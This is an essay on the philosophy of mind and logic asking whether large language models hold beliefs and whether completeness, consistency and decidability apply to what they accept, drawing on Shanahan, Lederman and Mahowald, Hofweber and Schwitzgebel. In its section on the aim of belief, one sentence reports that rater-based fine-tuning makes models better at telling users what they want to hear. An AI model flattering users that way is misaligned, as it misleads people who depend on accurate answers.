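# Whether large language models believe propositions, and whether completeness, consistency and decidability apply to them

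## What a language model computes, and what belief and the three logical properties mean

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and they answer questions about geography or medicine well enough that people routinely say that a model "thinks" or "knows" things. Philosophers disagree about whether this is literally true. Some hold that a model can believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia in much the same sense that a person can, while others regard the idea as a confusion about what kind of thing a model is.

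A second dispute concerns three terms from logic. A formal theory is complete if it settles every sentence of its language, consistent if it contains no contradiction, and decidable if a mechanical procedure can tell what belongs to it. Even if a model has something like a body of beliefs, it is not obvious that it makes sense to ask whether that body has these properties, partly because the words have other meanings in statistics and engineering.

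### From text to probabilities

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large arrangement of simple computing units whose connections have numerical weights. It receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token in the vocabulary, the network calculates the probability that it comes next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write the probability of a token given all the tokens before it as P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). Together, these probabilities are called the next-token distribution.

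Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a model might, to use invented numbers, give "Canberra" a probability of 0.71, "Sydney" 0.14, "a" 0.05 and "not" 0.03, with the remaining 0.07 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. To produce text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer ends. The program can always pick the most probable token, or it can sample, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Under sampling, about one run in seven would continue with "Sydney". A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the distribution before the draw. Because of sampling, two people can ask the same model the same question and get different answers, so it is awkward to speak of "the model's answer" in the singular.

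The context window is the text that the network can take as input at one time. It has a maximum length in tokens, and in a chat it holds the user's questions and the answers so far. The weights normally stay fixed during use, so differences between conversations come from the text in the window and the random sampling of tokens. For example, adding "My cousin fails every geography test. Yesterday he wrote:" before the same prompt should make "Sydney" much more probable, even though the weights are the same. An instance is a model together with one particular text in its context window.

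The weights come from training. In pretraining, engineers run the network over a collection of web pages, books and code, often trillions of words long, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights so that the tokens that came next in the text get higher probabilities. The resulting pretrained model continues text plausibly but follows instructions unreliably. The probability of 0.14 it gives "Sydney" is not a malfunction if many people on the internet make that mistake.

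Developers then train the model further, usually first on sample exchanges and then on human judgements of its output. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate answers, and developers use the ratings to train a second model that scores answers. They then use the scores to adjust the first model's weights. The result is a fine-tuned model, the kind that people usually use in a chatbot. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that raters can reward truthfulness as well as helpfulness or concision, so the probabilities can move away from what the pretraining text supports. After such training, the model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.97. Hofweber and colleagues also distinguish grounded models, which respond to the world through something like a camera. The most advanced models are trained again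 to write out intermediate steps before answering, so a bare "yes" may come at the end of a long generated text.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model cannot do anything grander, such as reasoning, because it only predicts the next token. The inference fails because fine-tuning optimises a model for other things, and because the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. For example, a network that engineers trained only to predict text may turn out to translate between languages. This seems right, but it only removes a quick argument against attributing beliefs to language models and does not supply an argument for doing so.

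The question of belief also involves the network's activations, the many layers of intermediate numbers it calculates between the prompt and the final distribution. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read off a property from these activations, for instance whether the statement in the prompt is true.

### What people believe when they believe something

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than everyday English does. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define it as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. Their examples include the beliefs that 2 + 2 = 4 and that God exists. A belief need not involve doubt or attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of ordinary adults, who believe that they have heads but hardly ever think about it.

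What a person believes is a proposition, which is what a declarative sentence expresses. A proposition can be true or false, and different sentences can express the same one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses the example of Galileo, who believed that the earth moves. He presumably did not put this in English, but "La terra si muove" and "The earth moves" express the same proposition, so an English speaker today can share his belief.

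Belief is a propositional attitude, a mental state in which someone takes a stance towards a proposition. A person can believe, hope, fear or doubt that the earth moves. Belief differs from hope or desire in its direction of fit, because a belief ought to match the world. On a dry day, it is a mistake to believe that it is raining, but not to wish for rain.

The difference between sentences and propositions matters for language models because a model's input is a particular string of tokens. Two wordings of the same question are different inputs, and the model may compute different output distributions for them. Anyone who ascribes a belief to a model therefore has to decide which responses to which wordings count toward that belief.

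Philosophers also disagree about when two sentences express the same proposition. Stalnaker, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, identifies a proposition with the set of possible situations in which it is true. Mathematical truths hold in every possible situation, so "1 + 1 = 2" and "the cosine of 0 is 1" would express the same proposition. A child who believes the first would then already believe the second, which seems absurd. Stalnaker responds by treating mathematical beliefs as beliefs about sentences, but few philosophers have followed him. If propositions are sets of situations, whoever believes a proposition also believes every claim logically equivalent to it. A believer can accept one of two equivalent claims and miss the other if propositions have a finer structure, closer to that of sentences.

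### Degrees of belief

A full belief is all-or-nothing acceptance of a proposition as true. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Betting gives the number a meaning. If someone thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed, her credence that it is open is 0.75, and she should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is open and nothing if it is closed. Credences are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability, which here require her credence that the restaurant is closed to be 0.25.

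Lotteries make it hard to maintain that full belief is simply credence above some threshold. Suppose someone holds one ticket in a fair lottery and has a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose. Some people find it intuitive that she does not *believe* it will lose, since she regards the matter as open. Yet she does believe that her son is at school, and her credence in that is much lower than 0.9999. Any threshold low enough for her credence about her son to count as belief is also low enough for her credence about the ticket. One could reply that she does believe the ticket will lose and is just reluctant to say so flatly. Still, the case is a good reason not to assume from the start that full belief is the same as high credence.

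A next-token distribution is also not a set of credences, although both consist of numbers between 0 and 1. Hofweber and colleagues argue that the probabilities attach to tokens, which are generally smaller than propositions, and that they measure how likely a token is to appear next in a text, not how strongly anyone believes something. The Australian example illustrates both points. Some of the 0.05 on "a" belongs to continuations such as "a planned city called Canberra", and some of the 0.03 on "not" to "not Sydney but Canberra", so the 0.71 on "Canberra" understates the probability that the text will name the right city. A well-informed person forecasting internet text might also put 0.14 on "Sydney" while having no doubt about the capital. Hofweber and colleagues think that one can still derive credences from token probabilities, by comparing how probable assent and dissent are after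 a direct question.

### Information without belief

The shortest argument that language models have beliefs is too simple, according to Hofweber and colleagues. It holds that many models know Paris is the capital of France, because they reliably give that answer when asked, and that whoever knows something also believes it. Hofweber and colleagues object that people can learn things from an object that itself knows nothing. A reader learns from a dictionary, but it is doubtful that the dictionary knows anything. A walker can learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, and nobody would say that the snow knows this. The dictionary and the snow both carry information, but having beliefs requires more than that.

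This means that reliable answers do not establish knowledge, but it does not show that a language model is relevantly like a dictionary. A dictionary does nothing with its entries, whereas a model's output can combine information from many sources to answer a question that nobody has written down before. Whether that is the kind of use belief requires depends on the account of belief. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a believer must have an internal representation of the proposition that it can readily use to draw inferences and work out how to get what it wants. On rival accounts, belief depends on a creature's pattern of behaviour, and its inner workings are incidental. The snow has no beliefs on either kind of account, but the case of a language model is much less clear.

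### Theories and their properties

In logic, one sentence follows from others if it is true in every case where they are all true. The deductive closure of a set of sentences is the set together with everything that follows from it. A theory is a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it. PlanetMath's *first-order theory* notes that some authors call any set of sentences a theory. The stricter definition is more useful for discussing language models because it lets us ask whether the sentences a model accepts form a theory.

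A theory is complete if it contains, for every sentence of its language, either that sentence or its negation. A set of sentences is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* defines a theory as consistent if it never contains both a sentence and its negation. The two definitions of consistency are equivalent for theories, because theories contain all their own consequences, but the textbook's definition is too weak for sets that do not. For example, the set consisting of "P", "if P then Q" and "not Q" does not contain both a sentence and its negation, yet a contradiction follows from it.

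A set is decidable if some mechanical procedure always halts with the correct answer to whether a given item belongs to it. A mechanical procedure is a finite list of instructions that require no ingenuity, and there is no limit on how long it may take to finish. Some undecidable sets still have a mechanical procedure that lists their members one after another. Every member eventually appears on the list, but someone waiting for an item that isn't a member may never learn that it isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* calls these sets "semi-decidable".

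A tiny language shows how the properties work. It has two atomic sentences, P ("Canberra is the capital of Australia") and Q ("It is snowing in Canberra"), and builds all its other sentences from these with "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". There are only four combinations of truth and falsity for P and Q:

| P | Q | P or Q | not Q | if P then Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | true |
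| true | false | true | true | false |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | false | true | true |

The closure of P is P and everything that follows from it. P is true in the top two rows of the truth table, so a sentence belongs to the closure exactly when it is true in both of them. "P or Q" therefore belongs. "Q" is false in the second row and "not Q" is false in the first, so the closure contains neither and is incomplete. It is consistent, because all its members are true in the first row and a contradiction is true in no row. It is also decidable, even though it has infinitely many members, because we can test any sentence, however long, by filling in its column and checking the top two entries.

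There are sixteen ways to fill in a column of four entries, so every sentence of this language is equivalent to one of sixteen. Four of these follow from P, and their negations contradict it. P neither implies nor contradicts the other eight. Adding Q to P leaves only the first row, which makes the closure complete while keeping it consistent and decidable. Adding "not P" to P leaves no rows, so every sentence follows. The closure is then inconsistent, and trivially complete and decidable. PlanetMath's definition of completeness excludes such cases by requiring consistency.

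A complete theory is decidable if it follows from axioms that a mechanical procedure can recognise. If the theory is consistent, a procedure can decide whether a sentence belongs to it by listing the theory's members until either the sentence or its negation appears. If the theory is inconsistent, every sentence belongs to it, so the answer is always yes. The converse fails, because the closure of P is decidable but not complete. The condition on the axioms is also necessary. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic is complete and consistent, but Gödel's theorems imply that it has no such axioms and is undecidable.

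A language model's nearest counterpart to such a set is its assent set, the sentences it accepts under a fixed procedure of questioning. A researcher might ask "Is it the case that P?" in an otherwise empty context window and count P as accepted if the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no". The assent set may not be a theory. A model could accept "P" but not "P or Q", in which case its assent set would differ from the deductive closure of that set. Anyone who calls the model incomplete has to specify which set they mean, since the closure may contain a sentence or its negation when the assent set contains neither.

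### Other meanings of the same words

"Complete" has several other technical uses. A proof system is complete if it can prove every valid sentence, meaning every sentence that is true under all interpretations. The standard proof systems for first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", are complete in this sense, even though many first-order theories are incomplete. In the small language, for example, a good proof system will prove "Q or not Q", which is valid, but will prove neither "Q" nor "not Q", since neither is valid. Economists call a person's preferences complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This has no direct bearing on which sentences the person accepts. A programming language or machine is Turing-complete if, with unlimited memory, it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is the simple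 imaginary computer that Alan Turing used to make the idea of a mechanical procedure precise. A proof that some type of language model is Turing-complete would not show whether the model's assent set is complete.

"Consistent" is probably the more misleading word. Statisticians call an estimation method consistent if its estimates converge on the true value as the data grow. A training method could meet that standard and still produce a model full of contradictions. If half of all texts on some subject asserted P and half denied it, a model that matched those texts more and more closely would end up asserting and denying P about equally often.

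Engineers often call a model consistent if it gives the same answer to different wordings of a question, or to the same wording on repeated runs. This kind of stability doesn't guarantee logical consistency. A model that answered "yes" to every question would be perfectly stable, but it would accept both "P" and "not P". The two notions overlap in one case. If a model accepts a sentence and also accepts the negation of a paraphrase of that sentence, the sentences it accepts contradict each other.

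Logicians use "undecidable" in two ways. A sentence is undecidable in a theory if the theory contains neither the sentence nor its negation, and a set is undecidable if no procedure can determine whether any given item is a member. For example, Q is undecidable in the closure of P, although that closure is a decidable set.

### Two separate questions

Whether a language model believes anything is a separate question from whether completeness, consistency and decidability apply to it. A critic who alleges a category error may object to ascribing beliefs to a machine, or to ascribing logical properties to something that is not a set of sentences.

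Even if completeness, consistency and decidability apply to a model's assent set, that alone is no evidence that the model believes the sentences in it. The closure of P, for example, has no beliefs, but it is consistent, incomplete and decidable.

Having beliefs does not guarantee definite logical properties either. People have beliefs, but it is not clear that a person's beliefs form a definite set of sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example, which Stalnaker took from Dennett, of a child who learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" without really understanding it and gradually comes to understand it as an adult does. At some point the child half believes it, and there is no clear answer to whether the sentence belongs on a list of the child's beliefs. A language model might also have beliefs that don't form a definite set, or it might have a sharply defined assent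 set and no beliefs.

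## The view that calling a language model a believer is a category error

Some critics think a language model is the wrong kind of thing to have beliefs, true or false. In their view, anyone who says that a model believes Canberra is the capital of Australia has made a category mistake.

### What the charge requires

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the term famous in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). His best-known example is a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices and then asks where the university is. The visitor assumes that the university is another item of the same kind, when it is the way all of these are organised. Ryle thought Descartes had made a similar mistake in treating the mind as a further thing hidden inside the body and moving it.

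More evidence about how well language models answer questions does not settle whether calling them believers is a category error. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia does not support the critic's case, because people who have beliefs also get things wrong. Correct answers do not refute it either, since a dictionary contains plenty of them but has no beliefs. The critic has to name something that belief requires and show that a model cannot have it because of the kind of thing it is.

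Ryle's own account of belief doesn't clearly support the charge of a category error. He held that someone who believes the ice is thin is disposed to say so, to agree with others who say so, to warn people and to skate warily. A language model can say the ice is thin, agree and warn people, but it can't skate, and it isn't obvious from Ryle's account how many of these dispositions a believer can lack.

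Hofweber and colleagues draw a related distinction between being arational and being irrational. Something is arational if the standards of rationality do not apply to it, as with a toaster, and irrational if they do apply and it fails to meet them, as with a person who holds contradictory beliefs. In these terms, the critics claim that language models are arational.

### Predicting words and knowing facts

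*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) distinguishes the "bare-bones" model, which is the network and its trained weights, from the larger system that developers build around it, such as a chatbot. The bare model only produces likely continuations of text. According to Shanahan, someone who gives it the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is asking which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of publicly available English text, rather than asking about the history of space travel, although "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to both questions.

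A model will also probably continue "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", and "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little star". A reader knows that Armstrong's walk happened and that Frodo's return happens only in a novel. In the nursery rhyme, the only fact at issue is which words come next. The bare model predicts the next words in all three cases, so nothing in its task distinguishes sentences that are true of the world.

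Even if a model knows that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", Shanahan says it is a category mistake to equate this with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. By comparison, someone can know that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but she cannot know *that twinkle twinkle little*, because those words do not express anything that could be true.

This shows that the two pieces of knowledge are different, but not that a model can have only the one about words. In Shanahan's example, Bob tells his friend Alice that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and he presumably knows both the geographical fact and which word is likely to come next. The argument therefore also depends on Shanahan's premise that nothing counts as a belief about the world unless the believer can revise it in light of evidence from the world. Bob can look at a map, ask someone who has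 been there, or debate it with Alice. The bare model has only text and cannot check its words against anything else. Shanahan compares it to an encyclopedia, which contains knowledge but doesn't literally know anything.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) answer critics who call talk of belief superfluous because next-token prediction already explains everything a model does. They point out that this argument works only if accepting one explanation means rejecting the other. Someone can explain why a woman took an umbrella by citing her belief that it would rain or the activity of her neurons, and most people accept both explanations. A critic who thinks that matrix multiplication rules out belief in a model has to explain why neurons do not rule it out in people. Grzankowski and colleagues add that predicting the next token can itself be a logic task,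 as when the prompt is "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is".

Even if the explanations compete, the critic still has to show that the one without beliefs is better. It is more economical, but "it predicted the next token" fits any output, so nobody can use it to tell in advance what a model will get right. An explanation in terms of mental states can be tested and found wrong. If a model passes a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs because it has a general grasp of such beliefs, it should pass other tests of the same ability. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that some debunking explanations succeed. For example, models train on many human descriptions of conscious experience, which plausibly explains why they can produce such descriptions without being conscious.

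This reply mostly doesn't answer Shanahan's demand for evidence from the world. He claims both that we can explain the output without mentioning beliefs and that the bare model lacks something every believer has.

A bare model's lack of contact with the world is also less complete than Shanahan suggests. He claims that no mechanism a network develops can be sensitive to whether its word sequences are true. But people write that Burundi is south of Rwanda largely because it is. If the geography were different, the texts would be different, and so would a model trained on them. Bob probably learned the fact from a text too. The important difference is that he can go on to check it, whereas a bare model would repeat an error that all its texts shared. The bare model's contact with the world is therefore indirect, and its errors are hard to correct.

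Shanahan does not extend the charge of category error to whole systems. He says the idea of a complete dialogue system having beliefs makes sense, although he thinks a simple question-answering system has none. He finds the word "belief" a little less misleading for a system that regularly consults outside sources and corrects its answers accordingly. He is similarly open to a system that forms hypotheses about an image, verifies them, perhaps by asking a person, and then trains its language model not to repeat the false ones. Most image systems he discusses instead rely on correlations between pictures and words, so they may output the word "dog" because the picture shows a kennel.

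Putting a language model in a robot brings the system even closer to the human case. Shanahan discusses SayCan, in which a language model suggests useful actions, such as finding a sponge to clean up a spill, while a separate module uses the robot's sensors to judge which actions are feasible. He remains cautious because SayCan uses language in a very narrow way and its language model learned from text alone. But in the published version of *Talking about Large Language Models*, he writes that the concept of belief becomes "increasingly applicable" as developers add tools, images and bodies. Chatbots that search the web or run code before answering are now common, so this concession applies to much of what people use today.

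A footnote in Shanahan's earlier version narrows the disagreement further. When he asks whether a system "really" has beliefs, he is asking whether we would still want to use the word once we knew more about how the system works. He doesn't assume that there is a deep fact of the matter. Someone could accept this as advice about careful speech and still think that the answer for some systems is yes.

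### Models as libraries

The psychologist Alison Gopnik describes language models as a "cultural technology", like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have already written. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call their version of this idea bibliotechnism, the view that models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

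Unlike printing presses, language models often write sentences that nobody has written before. If a model has no intentions, it is unclear how these sentences can mean anything. Lederman and Mahowald first defend bibliotechnism against this difficulty. They distinguish basic meaning, which a word has when an agent writes it, from derivative meaning, which a copy has because of its causal link to an original. If a biography of Shakespeare blows into a malfunctioning photocopier, his name on the accidental copies still refers to him. A bibliotechnist has to show that new sentences can also have derivative meaning.

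Lederman and Mahowald approach this through two simpler programs. The first picks single words at random from a collection of human texts. Each word inherits its meaning from the text it came from, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole is an accident, like sand that the wind has blown into the shape of letters. The second program takes a human sentence and swaps one name for another. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564", which is false and perhaps new, but still meaningful, because it inherits its structure as well as its words from human text.

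Modern models do not swap names in this way, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models preserve something similar, which they call intelligibility. A string of words is intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. Models trained on intelligible text overwhelmingly produce intelligible text, and if they were trained on gibberish they would produce gibberish. Because of this dependence, the borrowed words form meaningful sentences, but the sentences need not be true, so a model can also make things up. The defence seems to succeed for ordinary prose, and it lets a critic accept that a chatbot's answers are meaningful without crediting the chatbot with any beliefs.

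Names that a model coins itself are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who published a pamphlet against the French monarchy, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. If the model succeeded at the task, nobody in its training data had used the name for him, so it had no original to copy. They also imagine a model that draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes it. In that case, the parts being named did not exist before the model drew them.

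A bibliotechnist could try to find the missing intention in some human being, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **Raters**, whose feedback shaped the model. Models without such training also produce apparently meaningful text, and Lederman and Mahowald expect that they could coin names too.
- **Developers.** A thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its maker intended its readings to stand for temperatures. But if one team built a model to measure how probable sentences are and another built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the second model's names referred to anything.
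- **Users**, who may intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description. The name would seem to refer just as well if a random process had happened to produce the prompt.
- **Readers**, who interpret the text. This is the most promising candidate, but it risks giving meaning to too much. If a species of frog evolved to make a noise like "rain" only on nights before rain, listeners could learn about the weather from it, although the frogs would not be speaking English.

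On a standard theory, a speaker introduces a name by intending to refer to something with it. A language model with intentions could do the same, which would explain how the new names it produces can refer to things. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the use of new names is some evidence that the models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least on the view that a system has these attitudes whenever they explain its behaviour well.

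The evidence is fairly weak, though. The description of Marion Starlight also fits Saint-Just reasonably well, since he sat on the same committee as Robespierre and went to the guillotine on the same day. So it is not clear that the name refers to one rather than the other, unless we already assume that the model had someone in mind. The picture is a better case because we can point to the named objects. Even so, a bibliotechnist might say that the model's data contain many examples of people naming things and then describing them, and that a model can inherit this pattern just as it inherits intelligibility. She would then have to explain how a name can acquire a reference without anyone intending it, which Lederman and Mahowald rightly regard as a substantial challenge.

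She could also deny that the newly coined names refer to anything. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for this view if it applies only to those names. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go much further, arguing that all model output is meaningless because literal meaning requires certain intentions that models cannot plausibly have. This removes the puzzle about names, but it also denies meaning to text that millions of people read and apparently understand.

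### The aim of belief

According to a third argument, a network may contain states that represent the world, even accurately, but none of these states are beliefs. The argument starts from the premise that belief aims at truth, an idea that philosophers associate with Bernard Williams's essay "Deciding to Believe" (1973). Hofweber and colleagues set out the argument in detail before replying to it.

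They first note that many representational states are not beliefs. Someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant represents herself as a chef, and her imagining is not defective just because she isn't one. If she *believes* that she is the head chef, her belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes her more confident in the kitchen. On this view, belief differs from imagination in its standard of correctness. A belief is correct only if it is true.

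A pretrained model's task is to match its data, so a state inside it does its job if it helps the model assign the right probabilities, even where the data are mistaken about Australia's capital. On this view, the state's standard of correctness is fit with the data rather than truth, so it is not a belief. Ruyant similarly argues, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, that these models represent a class of appropriate text that their makers construct, rather than representing the world directly.

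Hofweber and colleagues argue that the standard for a language model would still be how well it predicts text, even if the best way to predict text were to build an accurate internal model of the world the text describes. If a simple but inaccurate internal model predicted the data better than an accurate one, its inaccuracy would not be a flaw. An accurate internal model would likewise be useful as a means of predicting text. Its truth would be a side effect of successful prediction, whereas belief requires truth to be the standard.

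Hofweber and colleagues accept that this argument has force against pretrained models but think it need not apply to other models. Human raters can reward truthfulness, so fine-tuning may give a model's states the aim of being true. A camera could make the states responsive to what is in front of it, much as perception does for people. Developers could also train a model only on text selected for being true. The selection would have to be deliberate, because text that merely happened to be true would not give the states the function of being true.

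Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the appeal to fine-tuning has a weakness, because raters can only reward what they *think* is true. A rater who thinks Sydney is Australia's capital will mark "Canberra" down, and on any question where most raters are mistaken, the training will favour a false answer. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, say these methods make models better at telling users what they want to hear. Shanahan thinks fine-tuning changes little, because a user who prompts a fine-tuned model is still asking about likely words, but now about likely words that raters would approve of.

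Hofweber and colleagues answer that people may be in a similar position, since perception arguably connects us only to how things appear. A child whose teacher rewards the answers that the teacher thinks are correct still ends up with beliefs. But the child could presumably form beliefs before she went to school, so the teacher's rewards did not have to give her states their aim, whereas the model's rewards are supposed to give its states theirs.

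Whether the reply succeeds depends on where a state's aim comes from. If it comes from the developers' intentions, then developers who want true answers and hire raters to identify them have made truth the standard, and a mistaken rater is like a faulty measuring instrument. If it comes from what training actually rewarded, the aim is closer to the raters' approval than to truth. Hofweber and colleagues seem to rely on both ideas. They say that fine-tuning can select states for their contribution to truthfulness, which concerns what training rewards, but they also require curated text to be true by design, which concerns what developers intend.

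Developers can also train a model without relying on raters' opinions, by rewarding it for solving mathematics problems with known answers or for writing code that passes a set of tests, although the tests can be faulty. This gives the reply a firmer basis in a few subjects, but it helps little with the capital of Australia unless a person writes an answer key.

Even if fine-tuning makes truth the standard for some of a model's representations, something more has to make them beliefs, such as the way the model uses them in drawing conclusions. A fuel gauge that reads "full" when the tank is empty is defective because it is wrong, but hardly anyone would say that it has a false belief.

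Philosophers also disagree about how belief is related to norms. Hernandez Flowerman, a philosopher at Bentley University, distinguishes three positions. Some philosophers deny that there are any norms of belief. Others accept a norm only in a trivial or conceptual sense, roughly as it is part of the concept of a goal in football that the ball crosses the line. The rest, whom she calls normativists, think the norm is a real requirement. She argues that if either the conceptual or the normativist position is correct, language models cannot have beliefs, given their structure. Her conclusion is broader than the one Hofweber and colleagues draw about pretrained models, but it depends on belief having norms, so someone who denies that can reject it.

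Norms other than truth may also govern belief. In *Interpretivism and norms*, Curry (2020) draws on work by philosophers and psychologists to argue that many standards govern how people attribute beliefs to one another. He concludes that philosophers who tie belief to interpretation must either give up the idea that norms are essential to belief or accept a varied set of norms that changes with context. If he is right, a model's states could fail one standard and still be beliefs.

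### When a contradiction is irrational

The argument from the aim of belief affects how we should judge a model that contradicts itself. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that pretrained models are generally arational. Their training text contains contradictions, so they would have to depart from it to be consistent, which would conflict with their task. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions, so someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't must be wrong about the world. If fine-tuning gives a model's states the aim of truth, the same reasoning applies to the model, and its contradictions are failures of rationality.

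A fine-tuned model was first a pretrained one, and Hofweber and colleagues think that it is still subject to both standards, consistency and matching text. If it affirms a claim in one answer and denies it in another, it is difficult to tell whether it has failed to be consistent or has correctly matched inconsistent text. To distinguish the two, they suggest training models from scratch on artificial text whose consistency researchers control. Researchers don't have this control over the text behind today's large models, which is known to be inconsistent and is far too large to check for every contradiction.

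## The view that belief is a pattern in behaviour

Many philosophers think a system believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia if it behaves as a believer would across a wide enough range of situations. In their view, its inner workings matter only because they produce that behaviour. The critics who allege a category error ask instead what a model's states are for, or whether it can check its words against the world, which are harder to observe.

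### Dispositions and interpretations

Ryle's account of the belief that the ice is thin is an example of dispositionalism, the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and reason as one would if it were true. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, gives the example of believing that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this will say so and refuse to wear them, unless something interferes. She might stay quiet to spare a friend's feelings, and if she wanted to put off a suitor, she might wear dungarees to dinner because she finds them hideous. Nobody could list all the dispositions in advance, but anyone who understands the belief can add to the list.

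Interpretationists, of whom Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson are the best known, hold that a system has whatever beliefs we would ascribe to it in the interpretation that best makes sense of its whole behaviour as broadly rational. Dennett describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer, or evolution, shaped it to work. From the intentional stance, we ask what it ought to believe and want, given its needs and what it can perceive, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. For example, we predict that a thirsty animal that can see a pond will walk towards it, unless it believes that a predator is waiting there. Dennett counts a system as a genuine believer if this method reliably yields many predictions that we couldn't feasibly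 get in another way.

Lederman and Mahowald use a simpler criterion, which is only that such attitudes explain a system's behaviour well. They stress that a system can meet this criterion without being conscious or intelligent.

Schwitzgebel calls a view of belief superficialist if it makes belief depend only on readily observed facts rather than deeper ones such as brain structure. Both dispositionalism and interpretationism qualify. To defend superficialism, he imagines two friends, Trina and Jordan, who say, do and feel everything that goes with finding dungarees hideous, but Jordan's mind has a very different internal architecture. We could say that Trina "believes" they are hideous and Jordan "schmelieves" it. But we would soon want a word for what the two have in common, because we rely on that to know which birthday presents to avoid, and the new word would serve the purpose that "believes"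 serves now.

This is a good argument about which concept is useful. It is less helpful for deciding whether a particular system fits it, because we only see a sample of anyone's behaviour. If Jordan's architecture were strange enough, we might reasonably wonder whether she would keep behaving like Trina in situations we hadn't tried. So even a superficialist can have reason to look inside a language model to find out what it is disposed to do.

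### Belief without consciousness

Schwitzgebel's own theory, liberal dispositionalism, includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as a feeling of revulsion at the sight of dungarees. A system with no experiences at all could therefore be at best a borderline believer. He expects experts to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious, and people will need to talk about these systems in the meantime. He therefore introduces a substitute, belief*, which carries no commitment to consciousness. Roughly, a language model has a belief* that P if:

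- it consistently outputs P, or something with similar content, when someone asks about P directly;
- it often does so when P is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies P, professes ignorance about P, or denies something that obviously follows from P and its other beliefs*;
- when P and its other beliefs* obviously imply Q, and Q matters to what it is writing, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes it easier to output Q later;
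- these tendencies are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P.

This is much more demanding than membership of an assent set, which requires only a "yes" to one question. Suppose a model says that Canberra is the capital of Australia but answers "Sydney" when asked where Australia's parliament sits. The sentence about Canberra is in its assent set, but the model arguably has no such belief*. The conditions also require a little consistency and deductive closure, but only where the logical connections are obvious.

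In March 2025, Schwitzgebel found that the models then available did not generally meet these conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes chose waffles over eggs, sometimes chose eggs, and sometimes declined to choose. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, listed the elements in order and then concluded that it was cobalt. However, he thought models were stable enough to have beliefs* about common knowledge, such as the capital of France. Developers have since replaced both models, and their successors would probably do better on the periodic table. Improvement on the waffle question is less certain, because there may be no fact that would make their answers consistent.

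For Schwitzgebel, an ascription of belief* only has to be good enough for the purpose at hand, so he does not look for a sharp boundary. Suppose a robot in a nursing home goes to the drawer where it left the pills yesterday, but someone has moved them. It is useful to say that the robot thinks the pills are still there. Schwitzgebel predicts that people will eventually drop the asterisk and use "belief" to mean what "belief*" means now.

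### One goal or a whole mind

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, adopts a theory of Dennett's kind because it is generous to language models. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Honoré de Balzac was married, and it named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a woman called Sally should go there if she wanted to see where Balzac, her favourite author, got married. Frankish argues that we could have predicted the gist of these answers only by ascribing to the model the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. The design stance predicts only that the reply will be suitable, not what it will be.

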